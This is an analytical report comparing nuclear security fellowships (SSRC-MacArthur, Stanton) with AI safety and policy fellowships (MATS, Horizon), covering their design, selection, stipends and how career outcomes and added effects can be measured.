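# Fellowship Pipelines in Nuclear Security and AI Safety: Careers, Evidence and Transfer

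## What the fellowships are and how a career outcome can be measured

A fellowship pipeline selects people, funds their training or placement, and is meant to lead them into jobs in a particular field. Foundations built such pipelines for nuclear security during the Cold War, and donors have built others for AI safety and AI policy since the early 2020s. Many programs fund and train fellows in cohorts so that they learn from and get to know one another. Fellows usually work at a host institution, such as a university center, think tank or government office.

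### The two fields and four of their programs

The Stanton Foundation's *International and Nuclear Security* defines nuclear security broadly, to include nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons to more states), the weapons, force posture (how a state deploys its weapons and plans to use them), and nuclear energy where it relates to security. Some of this work is technical. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, trains fellows for missions that include treaty verification, nuclear forensics, and safeguards (checks that nobody diverts civil nuclear material to weapons). Other work belongs to political science and history, and the fellowships combine the two. The fellows in NSSPI's *Texas A&M Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Participate in 2025 Fellows Meeting*, for example, have a nuclear engineer and a political scientist as mentors. States own the weapons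 and negotiate the treaties, so the employers are mostly government departments, national laboratories, universities and think tanks.

AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as people intend and keeping them from doing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend), interpretability (working out from a model's internals how it arrives at its outputs), security and governance. AI policy is the related work of writing rules for AI and advising on them. The organizations whose staff mentor fellows at MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, give a fair idea of who employs people in the field. They include the frontier AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. They also include the UK government's AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, and RAND,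 a think tank that also hosts nuclear fellows.

Four programs recur throughout the comparison. The SSRC-MacArthur program, which the Social Science Research Council ran with MacArthur Foundation money from the 1980s, supported young scholars of international peace and security. The Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows program pays predoctoral and postdoctoral scholars and junior faculty to do policy-relevant nuclear research, normally for twelve months, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Program*. MATS gives fellows a mentor and funding for about three months of AI safety research, and it offers some of them a further six to twelve months, according to its *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*. The Horizon Fellowship places experts in AI, biotechnology or another new technology in Congress, the executive branch or a think tank in Washington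 for up to two years, according to its 2027 call for applicants in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

### Why funders pay for people

A project grant pays for a piece of research, and the work normally ends when the money runs out. A fellowship also pays for some research, but the funder hopes the fellow will go on to do decades of further work that somebody else will pay for.

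Kennette Benedict, who directed MacArthur's peace and security program from 1991 to 2005, recalls the foundation's reasoning in the early 1980s in a conversation with two of its staff (Benedict, Platz and Schlater, in *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*). After Vietnam, many young people wanted nothing to do with international security, so few entered the field, and thinking about nuclear weapons stayed fixed on deterrence. Jerry Wiesner, a MacArthur board member, expected graduate students and postdoctoral fellows to ask "rude questions" that would make established scholars reconsider their views. The Social Science Research Council's *Items* (1994) gives knowing the adversary as a primary reason for many of the Cold War programs that trained international scholars, including private ones.

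Governments and newer donors talk more about staffing. According to Berkeley Lab, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, started its Nonproliferation Stewardship Program in 2020 to preserve technical capabilities and a skilled workforce. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, the charity adviser Founders Pledge describes the organization behind the Horizon Fellowship as bridging a talent gap between technical experts and the US government. MATS also describes its mission in terms of a talent pipeline.

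These aims need different measures. An agency that fears losing its specialists can learn a good deal by counting how many fellows stay in the field. Wiesner's hope is harder to check, because a fellow could spend a whole career in the field without asking rude questions.

### The outcome measures

The placement rate is the share of selected fellows who receive a position for the fellowship period. It is informative only where selection and placement are separate steps. Horizon selects and trains its fellows before they look for a host, so some could fail to find one. The program reports a matching rate of nearly 100%. Stanton applicants must apply through a host institution, and MATS mentors rank applicants for their own research streams before offers go out. Anyone admitted to either program already has a place, so the design itself produces a placement rate near 100%.

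The retention rate is the share of former fellows working in the field at a stated time after the fellowship. Horizon also reports in its call that over 90% of its alumni moved to full-time roles in policy and government once their fellowships ended. This figure is closer to a retention rate, but Horizon gives no date for it, so it could include someone who took a policy job and left within the year. It also covers all of policy and government, not just AI or biotechnology policy.

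It also matters which alumni the percentage covers. In one announcement, MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and gives a total of 446 fellows. Another MATS announcement limits the 80% to alumni who graduated before 2025, so the number of people is smaller than the 357 a reader might get by taking 80% of 446.

Measuring career outcomes also requires deciding which jobs count as part of the field. In its analysis of a 2024 alumni survey, MATS listed three alumni as working on AI capabilities, which means making models more powerful. One of them described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", pretraining being the first and largest stage in building a model. Whether that person has stayed in AI safety is a matter of judgement. The same problem arises in the nuclear field with, for example, a professor of international relations who writes about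 nuclear issues in one article out of five. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked up 647 people who had taken part in nine AI safety and governance fellowships and estimated that about 80% were still in AI safety. When a reader asked how he had defined that, he said he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit".

The next measure is how much fellows publish and sometimes how often others cite their work. The MIT Security Studies Program expects Stanton fellows to produce book manuscripts, articles, dissertations, chapters or reports. MATS reports more than 150 papers by its fellows, over 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37, meaning that 37 of the papers have at least 37 citations each. Outsiders can check these counts, but the counts are a poor guide to people in government, whose memos are rarely published. A paper with a senior co-author might also have been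 published without the fellow.

Seniority reached is the rank a former fellow holds at a given time, such as a tenured chair or the directorship of a government office. It is the closest measure to what funders mean by future leaders, but it takes the longest to show. The first SSRC-MacArthur fellows have had about four decades to rise, while MATS dates its work with fellows to the last four years, so comparing the two on seniority would mostly reflect how long their fellows have had to advance.

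### Added effect and selection effect

All these measures describe what happened to people who had a fellowship. A funder who must decide whether to pay for another cohort needs to know what the fellowship changed. The added effect is

Added effect = R1 − R0

where R1 is the retention rate with the fellowship and R0 is the rate the same people would have had without it. The same subtraction works for publications or seniority.

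An invented example shows how far R1 and the added effect can come apart. Programs A and B each train 100 fellows.

| Invented example | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows who stay in the field (R1) | 90 | 60 |
| Fellows who would have stayed anyway (R0) | 80 | 20 |
| Added effect | 10 | 40 |

Program A has a higher retention rate than Program B but adds only a quarter as many people to the field. If each fellowship cost $100,000, each program would spend $10 million, which is $1 million per additional person in the field for Program A and $250,000 for Program B.

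Nobody can observe R0, the retention rate the same fellows would have had without the fellowship. But R0 must lie between 0 and 100%, so the added effect, R1 − R0, must lie between R1 − 100% and R1. An observed retention rate (R1) of 80% is therefore compatible with anything from a gain of 80 percentage points to a loss of 20. A loss is possible because a fellowship can put people off the work or give them skills that are in greater demand elsewhere.

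The difference between R1 and the added effect is the selection effect, the part of fellows' later success that comes from choosing people who would have succeeded anyway. In the invented example, it accounts for 80 of Program A's 90 stayers. Ordinary good practice produces this effect, because selection committees look for able, committed people, who tend to find work in the field by some route. For its empirical research track, MATS gives more credit for research skills to applicants whose experience is already close to the work, which probably both improves the research done during the program and raises R0.

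Some nuclear security fellows also had academic careers before they were selected. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowship* lists each fellow's affiliation at the time of the award. Brian Blankenship was already an assistant professor at the University of Miami when he became a fellow for 2020–21, and Shuxian Luo was an assistant professor at the University of Hawai'i at Mānoa before her 2024–25 fellowship. A later professorship would be weak evidence that the fellowship led either of them into an academic career, though it may well have changed what they chose to study.

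Horizon does not require policy experience and recruits engineers, doctors and data scientists, among others, so its R0 may be lower than that of a program that picks people with policy experience. It will still be above zero, because people who apply to spend a year in a Washington office have usually already begun to consider a policy career.

Adding up the programs' results can count the same career more than once, because some people go through several programs and each program can include them in its own R1. Clay found that 139 of his 647 fellows (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. The formula for the added effect also leaves out the people fellows compete with. Where the number of posts is fixed, a fellow who enters the field may take a job that another capable person would have held, and the field then gains only the difference between their contributions.

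### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence on fellows' careers comes in four kinds. The table ranks them by how close each can bring a reader to the added effect.

| Evidence | On R1 | On R0 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Measures it | Estimates it from similar people without the fellowship |
| Survey | Measures it among those who reply | Collects fellows' own guesses |
| Roster | Measures it for every listed fellow whom a researcher can find | Nothing |
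| Reported rate | Gives the program's own figure | Nothing |

A comparison group consists of people who resemble the fellows but had no fellowship, such as applicants who narrowly missed out. Their retention rate is used as an estimate of R0. The estimate is less accurate when the groups differ in other ways. If the committee chose the stronger candidates, some of the difference between the groups existed before the fellowship began. Choosing fellows by lottery from equally qualified applicants would largely remove that problem.

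Surveys are the only other source with any bearing on R0, because alumni can say in them what they would have done otherwise. Their answers are opinions about something that didn't happen. In a MATS call for applicants, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, says that "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." His claim deserves some weight because he knows his own plans better than any outsider does. But he is also a MATS mentor, and a program advertising for applicants has no reason to print a statement from someone with the opposite view. According to an analysis of a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, respondents chose whether to take part, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to do so, and their views of the program's influence are not a controlled estimate.

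Roster tracing means taking a published list of fellows and looking up each person's later jobs. It can't measure R0, but it is better than a survey for finding out where people went, because it can include fellows who ignore questionnaires and another researcher can repeat the search. This holds only if the list is complete. Clay's dataset covers people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, so it may underrepresent those who left the field, who have less reason to mention it.

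A reported rate comes last because a reader usually cannot see the names, the date or the definition behind it. Even an accurate rate supplies only R1, which leaves wide limits on the added effect.

### How fellowship programs usually measure themselves

Fellowship programs in other fields mostly study their outcomes through surveys and interviews. The *IFN 2026 Impact Study* (Davidovich and Washington, 2026) covered 23 programs, including the Rotary Peace Fellowship and the Fulbright Teacher Exchange, and drew on responses from 1,326 alumni and about 300 community partners. None of the programs specializes in nuclear security or AI safety. The study defines impact by the level at which a change occurs: in the fellow's own life or career, in an institution, in a community, or in the wider system of policies and influences. Of the 1,171 alumni who described a change, 1,051 described one in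 their own lives or careers and 561 described one in the wider system.

Retention in a field would be only one item at the individual level of this scheme, so the scheme captures outcomes that a retention rate misses, such as a new law. It is weaker on cause because it counts changes that alumni credit "fully or in part" to the fellowship, which makes attribution part of the definition, and it does not use R0.

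The study's results on cohorts have the same limitation. Alumni mentioned learning from their peers in 52% of the interview and focus-group passages about individual change, compared with 11% for mentoring and under 5% for financial support. This gives some reason to think fellows value cohort training, but it does not establish that the training alters careers. Davidovich and Washington caution that counting such overlaps does not test for correlation or causation. They also acknowledge that respondents may overstate their accomplishments and that most programs surveyed whichever alumni they could conveniently reach. One partner, the University Administration Support Program, ran a study with a control group, but few programs could do the same because most have no research staff.

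## How the SSRC-MacArthur and Stanton fellowships were designed

The SSRC-MacArthur program dates from 1985, and RAND's list of its Stanton fellows begins with the academic year 2010–11. Both programs were meant for early-career scholars who wanted to research security, but they differ in what fellows may study, where they work and what they must do by the end. Those rules affect which later careers would count as a success.

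### MacArthur's reasons and its first grants

Jerome Wiesner, the MacArthur board member who hoped that young scholars would ask rude questions, said in Physics Today's *MacArthur doubles the money for research on arms control* (June 1985) that, compared with the natural sciences, programs in security and arms control had never had good funding, "except for those that are captive of the Defense Department." He wanted to give the institutions already doing important work more secure funding, and to bring in more institutions and people from a wider range of disciplines.

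Writing about forty years later, Benedict and colleagues put more weight on the lack of new people entering the field when about 70,000 nuclear weapons existed. Their account is compatible with Wiesner's, because if Wiesner was right about the money, a graduate student who doubted official nuclear policy had good reason to choose another subject.

Wiesner planned the program over two years with two other board members, the medical researcher Jonas Salk and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. Ruth Adams was their staff director while she edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, then left the magazine to manage the program. By late January 1985 the foundation had announced grants to 25 programs around the country, according to *The Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation has been awarded a grant* (1985), a news release from UCSD, one of the recipients. The foundation planned to spend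 $25 million over three years, which *Physics Today* estimated would roughly double foundations' total annual spending on international security.

The largest grant of the first round, $6.24 million, went to the Social Science Research Council to fund 32 predoctoral and postdoctoral fellowships and two mid-career fellowships a year for five years. That comes to about $36,700 per fellowship per year, though fellows would have received less if the council paid its own costs from the grant. Stanford, Harvard and MIT each got $250,000 a year for three years, to use largely as they saw fit. MacArthur was spending about $1.25 million a year on the council's fellowships and $750,000 a year on these three centers combined.

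Benedict recalls that MacArthur funded individuals in three ways: it supported fellowships at major universities, used the council's fellowships to reach scholars outside them, and ran a research and writing program for journalists, activists and independent analysts. A scholar whose university had no security center could thus get money without winning a place at Harvard or Stanford. The division was not strict, at least by the 1990s. In 1994, three of the council's 15 new fellows came from Harvard, MIT and Stanford.

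### What the council required of its fellows

By 1994 the awards were called the SSRC-MacArthur Foundation Fellowships on Peace and Security in a Changing World. The council printed the rules and the year's awards in the issue of its bulletin that opens with Heginbotham's *Rethinking International Scholarship* (1994). Fellowships lasted two years, with separate tracks for postdoctoral researchers and for doctoral students writing dissertations.

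A year later the program was still inviting applications, with a deadline of 1 December 1995. Doctoral students had to complete everything except the dissertation by the following spring. The postdoctoral track was open to researchers in the first ten years of their postdoctoral careers. The council set no conditions on citizenship, residence or nationality for either award.

The most unusual rule was that every fellow had to train in skills from outside their own discipline, and the training had to make possible a significant departure from their earlier work. Ram Manikkalingam, for example, was a doctoral candidate in physics at MIT when he won a 1994 fellowship to study democracy and cultural difference in the United States, Colombia and Sri Lanka. A second year gives such a fellow time to learn another field's methods before having to produce anything in it.

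The council required each fellow to do something that their previous training had not prepared them for, so the same work was probably less likely to have happened without the fellowship. Some fellows might have done it anyway, since people already planning to change direction had every reason to apply. The rule probably also made it harder for fellows to get academic jobs. Departments mostly hire within their own disciplines, and a political scientist who spends a year learning physics has less to show a political science department at the end of it.

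Selection took place in two stages. In 1994, one subcommittee helped screen the dissertation applications and another helped screen the postdoctoral ones. A ten-member Committee on International Peace and Security, chaired by Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, then voted on the awards in March. It chose seven postdoctoral fellows and eight dissertation fellows, who came from anthropology, geography, history, international relations, physics and political science.

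The 15 fellowships awarded in 1994 were less than half of the 32 predoctoral and postdoctoral fellowships a year in the 1985 grant, but the program may have shrunk by less than that suggests. Each 1994 award ran for two years, so if the council had chosen a similar number the year before, it was supporting about 30 fellows at once.

The council also paid for small workshops on topics that tested established assumptions about peace and security. Only past or present fellows and others who had received money from MacArthur's security program could propose one. This gave former fellows a reason to stay in contact and some control over what the field discussed. The council funded ten workshops in 1993–94, including one on intervention in civil conflicts that Chetan Kumar of the University of Illinois ran with a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force.

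A separate competition paid for people from regions with few such opportunities to make short visits to universities and research centers outside their home region. Journalists, public servants and lawyers could apply, as well as scholars. In the 1994 round, the council chose eight visiting scholars from 103 applicants from Eastern Europe, Africa and the former Soviet republics, an acceptance rate of just under 8%. That rate is a poor guide to the odds in the main competition, which offered a much longer award and drew different applicants.

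### The widening of topics after the Cold War

Stanley Heginbotham, then the council's vice president, argued in his 1994 essay that much of the organization of international scholarship grew out of the Cold War, and that scholars risked mistaking those arrangements for scholarly standards. He expected funders to lose interest in deep knowledge of particular adversaries and instead fund work on themes, such as how countries build markets, elections and courts, or why ethnic and religious rivalries return. He also warned that private foundations faced cutbacks as their investment returns declined.

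His subject was international scholarship in general, but the council's security awards that year fit his description well. One dissertation fellow was studying regional identity in Istria, on the Adriatic coast. Others were working on the legal status of Tibetans in Nepal and on conservation projects in the eastern Caribbean. Movindri Reddy, a postdoctoral fellow, was comparing ethnic violence in South Africa, Sri Lanka and Punjab. Only one of the 15 project titles concerned nuclear weapons. Li Bin, a physicist at a research institute in Beijing, was studying on-site inspection under a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions. One of the ten workshops dealt with a proposed ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium used in bombs.

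MacArthur had also funded work much closer to weapons and war. *Letters*, from the Canadian peace organization Science for Peace, carries reports from two members who had won MacArthur Foundation Fellowships in International Peace and Security, a title the council also used for its awards. One was at Harvard, studying technologies relevant to biological warfare. The other, Barry O'Neill, taught industrial engineering at Northwestern University and planned a book that would use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to study how international conflicts escalate. Two projects are too few to show how the balance of topics changed over time.

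Breadth was part of the program's original plan. Wiesner had asked for more disciplines, and Benedict still thinks that focusing too much on the weapons alone has kept people from seeing the setting in which states hold them. On her view, an anthropologist of nationalism is a reasonable choice for a security fellowship. A critic could still say the 1994 list shows a drift away from the danger that had prompted the program. Heginbotham describes something similar in Cold War area studies, where funders kept supporting scholars whose work had no identifiable connection with Cold War concerns.

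Retention in nuclear security would be a poor measure of this program, because 14 of the 15 fellows chosen in 1994 had no visible nuclear topic while they held the award. If one of them later became a professor of ethnic politics, that fellow would count as a loss despite continuing the kind of work the council had selected. A fair measure would use the program's own definition of its field, international peace and security.

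### The Stanton year

In 1954 President Eisenhower appointed Frank Stanton, who ran the American broadcaster CBS, to a committee to draw up the first comprehensive plan for the country's survival after a nuclear attack. Stanton took charge of the plans for communications. He was a trustee of RAND for two decades and its chairman from 1961 to 1967. The foundation he created funds the Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows to continue those efforts.

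The Stanton Foundation places fellows at seven institutions. Three are policy research organizations: RAND, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The other four are universities. Harvard hosts fellows at its Belfer Center, Stanford at its Center for International Security and Cooperation, Texas A&M at its nuclear security center, NSSPI, and MIT at both its Security Studies Program and its department of nuclear science and engineering.

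Several of these centers had grown with MacArthur's help. Benedict remembers Stanford's as "a tiny little program" when MacArthur began to support it. She says MacArthur gave the Belfer Center some of its first funding in 1984 and later made the first grant to Harvard's Managing the Atom project, which now takes Stanton fellows. The Stanton Foundation could pay mainly for people because other donors had already helped build places for them to work.

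Hosts share a twelve-month format but set their own pay, eligibility rules and working conditions, which differ among RAND, CFR and the Belfer Center.

| Host | Who may apply | Stipend for the year | Working conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Postdoctoral scholars, tenure-track junior faculty and some doctoral students | $110,000, $137,000 and $75,000 respectively | Up to one day a week on research for RAND's clients |
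| CFR | Postdoctoral scholars who are US citizens | $101,000 for 2026–27 | At least three days a week in the office; no employment benefits |
| Belfer Center | Postdoctoral scholars and tenure-track junior faculty within five years of the PhD | $86,100 for postdoctoral scholars; case by case for junior faculty | In residence throughout; eligible for benefits |

The stipends are closer in value than they look, because CFR treats its fellows as independent contractors who have to buy their own health insurance, while Harvard's lower stipend comes with benefits. Unlike the other payments, RAND's rate for junior faculty serves to offset the year's salary that an assistant professor may have to give up to accept the fellowship.

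The program is small at each host. CFR awards one fellowship a year and RAND up to two, although it took three fellows in several earlier years. RAND lists 32 fellows from 2010–11 to 2026–27, with none in 2017–18 or 2023–24. By comparison, MacArthur paid the council to support 32 predoctoral and postdoctoral fellowships in a single year.

Each host has only a few fellows, so most of the training comes from senior staff. At CFR, the mentors are fellows in its research department. At NSSPI, two mentors shared two postdoctoral fellows in 2025–26. Solchan Han studied export rules for small modular reactors (compact nuclear power plants), and Milos Travar studied whether a more highly enriched reactor fuel could help a state build weapons. Once a year, fellows and mentors from the different hosts meet in Washington to present their research and talk to experts from government and think tanks.

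Stanton fellows get little training as a cohort. They share a funder and an annual meeting, but a fellow at CFR doesn't work alongside other Stanton fellows. The colleagues they learn from during the year are mostly people who already have jobs in foreign policy, which may be more useful for finding a job in the field. The SSRC-MacArthur rules also relied on individual training, with workshops for people who had already won support. Evidence that either program worked would therefore be of little use in judging the benefits of putting trainees together for months at a time.

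### University hosts, RAND and the Council on Foreign Relations

Harvard's Belfer Center accepts an article, a report or a book as the written product of the year. A postdoctoral scholar there can spend the year turning a dissertation into a book, which helps in a university job search. RAND expects policy-relevant studies, while CFR requires at least one policy-relevant document and a contribution to its own work on nuclear security.

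A fellow at RAND may spend up to a fifth of the working week on research that clients commission and pay for, which is RAND's ordinary business. This could work as a trial for both sides, because RAND's staff see how the fellow handles a client's question and the fellow finds out whether the work suits them. A university host can offer something similar only if it has a post to fill. Fellows at RAND spend the other four days on independent research, so their year differs only in degree from one at a university.

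The policy hosts also choose fellows from a wide range of academic backgrounds. Of the 32 people on RAND's list, 22 had or were completing doctorates in political science, international relations, public policy or a closely related subject. Another six had doctorates in physics or engineering, including two in engineering and public policy, and four were historians. A committee of RAND staff and outside experts on nuclear security selects the fellows.

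CFR accepts only US citizens, a restriction that RAND's published criteria do not include. The rule excludes foreign scholars who may be excellent analysts of nuclear policy. However, most US government posts that involve nuclear secrets are closed to noncitizens, so CFR's one place each year goes to someone who could at least apply for them. The SSRC-MacArthur program had no citizenship rule and funded a physicist from a Chinese research institute, which suited its interest in how security looked from other countries.

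All three hosts ask for a plan before the fellowship begins. CFR judges a proposal's feasibility as well as its quality. RAND asks everyone for a project proposal, and doctoral students must also have at least three approved dissertation chapters. These requirements are sensible when a fellow has twelve months to finish a project, but they favor people who are already well into nuclear research, so Stanton's R0 for work on nuclear security is probably fairly high. SSRC-MacArthur fellows had to move away from their previous work, so that work is a weaker guide to where they would have ended up without the fellowship.

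### Stated goals and the evidence needed to judge them

RAND says the Stanton program aims to develop "the next generation of thought leaders on nuclear security issues". NSSPI refers to the next generation of leaders and to scholarship that connects science, technology and policy. Someone who spends thirty years refining the standard account of deterrence and advising officials on it might well be a thought leader without asking Wiesner's rude questions.

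Neither aim comes with a way to tell whether it has been met. RAND does not say how it would recognize a thought leader, whether by official appointments, citations or invitations to testify before Congress. The fellows' formal duties concern the fellowship itself, such as writing a report or learning a new skill. The published terms from RAND, CFR and the Belfer Center do not require fellows to stay in nuclear work afterward, so a sponsor would have to follow up with former fellows to find out whether they had left the field.

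MacArthur did intend to track results, and in 1985 Physics Today expected it to monitor closely what Stanford, Harvard and MIT achieved with their grants. Benedict's account of the results concentrates on institutions and on the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, through which the United States helped Russia dismantle nuclear weapons. She credits the foundation with supporting the experts who developed the idea behind the program and with helping to pay for meetings where they discussed it with Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The experts she names include Ash Carter and William Perry, both later secretaries of defense. She does not say that any of them held one of the fellowships, so even if she is right about the policy, the success should be credited to MacArthur's grantmaking as a whole.

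Her account is also a former director's recollection, from a conversation the foundation published about its own record. A formal evaluation could have compared fellows with unsuccessful applicants, since the 1994 visiting scholar competition alone turned down 95. CFR calls its selection highly competitive, which suggests that Stanton hosts also reject people who could serve as a comparison group. The rules, awards and host descriptions show what the programs offered and whom they sought, but contain no estimate of what either program added to its fellows' careers.

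| | SSRC-MacArthur, mid-1990s rules | Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two years | Twelve months |
| Career stage | Doctoral students at the dissertation stage; researchers in their first ten postdoctoral years | Mainly postdoctoral scholars; some hosts also take junior faculty or doctoral students |
| Host | Fellows applied to the council, which chose them centrally | A partner university or policy research organization, through which the fellow applies |
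| Training | Required training in a new competence | Mentoring by the host's staff and an annual meeting of fellows |
| Obligation | Training that allows a significant departure from earlier work | Written work, which RAND and CFR require to be relevant to policy |
| Stated goal | Innovative, interdisciplinary research on how worldwide change affects security; in 1985, people from more disciplines | A new generation of "thought leaders" and policy-relevant research on nuclear security |

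## How AI safety and AI policy fellowships are designed

A Stanton host normally picks a scholar who already has a research project and gives them a year to carry it out. Fellowships in AI safety and AI policy take many people who are trying to enter the field. MATS gives them a research mentor, Horizon helps them find a post in Washington, and companies such as Anthropic run fellowships with their own staff as mentors.

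### Twelve weeks at MATS

MATS is an independent charity with offices in Berkeley and London. It planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, its largest cohort up to then, according to *Summer 2026*. It had 631 alumni when it invited applications for winter 2027, according to *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*.

MATS fellows work 40 hours a week, usually for twelve weeks, though the autumn 2026 program lasts ten. Each joins a stream, which consists of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. The streams in MATS's *Autumn 2026* give fellows very different amounts of freedom. Two mentors who study whether models deceive their overseers set the project's direction themselves. A biosecurity mentor lets fellows propose their own ideas, which the mentor must agree to. Anthropic's mentors share one stream and pitch projects at the start. Fellows try these out for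 about a week before saying which they prefer.

MATS fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, according to the program's *Frequently asked questions*. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who tracks the project and helps when it stalls. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end.

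Fellows also share an office, meals and housing, and *Applying to MATS* describes weekly social events and short talks where they explain their research to each other. This is much more cohort training than the Stanton fellows get from their annual meeting. In a testimonial that MATS publishes, Marius Hobbhahn explains how the program helped him and his colleagues start Apollo Research. He says that founders need to know and trust each other, and that at MATS they could see what others were working on, and how well it was going, without committing to anything.

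For winter 2027, MATS pays fellows $1,600 a week, or $19,200 over the twelve weeks, up from $1,250 a week earlier in 2026. It also covers travel and housing and provides weekday lunches and dinners. Excluding housing, the new rate would come to $83,200 over a full year, slightly less than the $86,100 the Belfer Center pays postdoctoral scholars. Fellows on technical projects can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, two and a half times their monthly stipend of $6,400.

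Anyone aged 18 or over, from any country, may apply to MATS, which can arrange J-1 visas for fellows who come to the United States. About half of its fellows are international. MATS doesn't require experience in AI safety, and it encourages applications from policy professionals, including people with a background in nuclear policy.

In practice the bar is higher than these rules suggest. MATS tells applicants they should already be familiar with the main accounts of how AI could cause harm, and recommends that they first gain experience in a research program such as SPAR or a technical boot camp such as ARENA. People who follow this advice have shown some commitment to the field before MATS selects them, which probably raises R0.

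### Selection for the 2026 cohorts

MATS leaves the final choice of fellows mostly to mentors. *MATS mentor selection* describes a "chain of trust" in which advisers choose the mentors and the mentors choose the fellows. This lets MATS support research that its staff may not be expert enough to judge.

With more than 2,000 applicants, however, somebody has to choose which applications the mentors read. An unsigned analysis, *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, gives the numbers for summer 2026.

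| Stage, summer 2026 | Applicants remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the initial screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 40% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 65% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 36% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 67% |

Applicants that summer first described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks, which are broad areas such as theory or policy. Language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, then rejected applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard and scored the rest against written criteria. For the empirical track, where fellows run machine-learning experiments, the criteria covered research skills, technical ability and soft skills. According to *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, the policy tracks replaced technical ability with analytical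 communication.

Scoring removed 1,187 MATS applicants, more than any other step. Those who passed applied to particular streams, whose mentors could interview them or set them a task before ranking the ones they wanted. MATS waitlisted the 63 people who were ranked but received no offer. Overall, 5.7% of applicants received an offer, compared with about 16% of those who reached the mentors.

The analysis does not appear on MATS's own website, so its account of the language model should be read with some caution. Its totals are consistent with MATS's published plan for 120 fellows that summer and stated selection rate of about 4–7%. MATS's description of selection for winter 2027 mentions central evaluations followed by mentor review, but no screening by a language model. Applicants may not use language models to write their applications unless a particular test or form allows it.

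*A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* covers 14 applicants who reached the mentors despite low scores because they had done very well on CodeSignal, a coding test. Mentors ranked five of them and none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the usual way. The numbers are small, but the scoring may have missed something that mentors wanted.

*My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes the autumn round from an applicant's perspective. The applicant had just graduated in mathematics and computer science from UVA and had written three papers, none about AI safety. The initial application took about two hours. A week later, MATS invited the applicant to take a coding test and a test of research judgment, and to apply to streams, all within about a week.

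The applicant spent 20 to 25 hours writing about 4,500 words for nine streams, and scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, apparently a low result. After several weeks without news, OpenAI's safety team, which had a stream at MATS, offered a 25-minute interview. The applicant had to present a paper received the day before and discuss possible research. The other eight streams had rejected the applicant, but OpenAI's made an offer within days of the interview.

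By then the applicant had a place on a master's course in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, and gave it up to join MATS. The degree was the applicant's best alternative but a slower way into the same field, so the applicant might well have ended up working in AI safety anyway. Most of MATS's effect on this career could be the time it saved, which a retention rate measured several years later would not show. MATS describes its aim as accelerating researchers, so a fair evaluation would measure how much sooner fellows began useful work as well as how many stayed.

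The selection process also seems to be a fairly weak predictor of who will do well. *MATS fellow selection — cross-part analysis* (2026) compares applications from earlier cohorts with the ratings mentors later gave their fellows. CodeSignal test scores predicted who got in but were almost unrelated to those ratings. Information from the application accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts.

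These figures cover only people MATS admitted. If nearly all of them could code well, small differences in their scores might be of little use to mentors, even though someone who couldn't code would have struggled. The mentors also rated fellows they had chosen themselves. Still, the results give some reason to think people just above and just below the line are similar, which would make near-miss applicants a useful comparison group.

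### The extension

Fellows who want to continue can apply for another six to twelve months of funded research. They need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers assess the work from the first twelve weeks without knowing whose it is. For the winter 2027 cohort, the extension pays $7,680 a month. Fellows can work from one of MATS's hubs or, with their mentor's approval, remotely.

MATS accepts about 80% of the fellows who apply for its extension, and about 75% of all fellows continue into it. If both figures hold for the same cohorts, roughly 94% of fellows apply. The extension accounts for about 60% of all the time fellows spend at MATS, more than the twelve-week program.

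A fellow who continues spends roughly nine to fifteen months at MATS, about as long as a Stanton fellow spends at a host. But MATS can see twelve weeks of research before it commits the rest of the money, while a Stanton host has to decide based on a proposal and a record of earlier work. A fellow who finds that research doesn't suit them has also spent only three months on it.

Six months after the main program ends, many fellows will still be doing AI safety research funded by the MATS extension. Counting them as retained in a career survey would show that MATS had renewed their funding, but not that anyone else wanted to hire them. For most fellows, surveys should measure the follow-up period from the end of the extension.

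MATS has begun to recruit more experienced people separately. Its *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes a residency with three tracks, including one for established academics and industry professionals who want to move into AI safety. Applications for the 2027 winter intake close on 31 October 2026.

### The Horizon Fellowship and its Career Accelerator

Horizon recruits people who know a technology and teaches them about government. Horizon says applicants for the 2026 fellowship could show their expertise through a job, research, policy writing, courses or private study. The program has also taken historians and lawyers.

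Applicants can choose from three tracks. The executive branch track leads to a federal agency, the Congress track to the office of a member or a committee, and the think tank track to a policy research organization in Washington. All fellows go through the same training and placement process. Recent graduates can enter through a junior version of the think tank track, which has a different pay package and doesn't allow placements in government.

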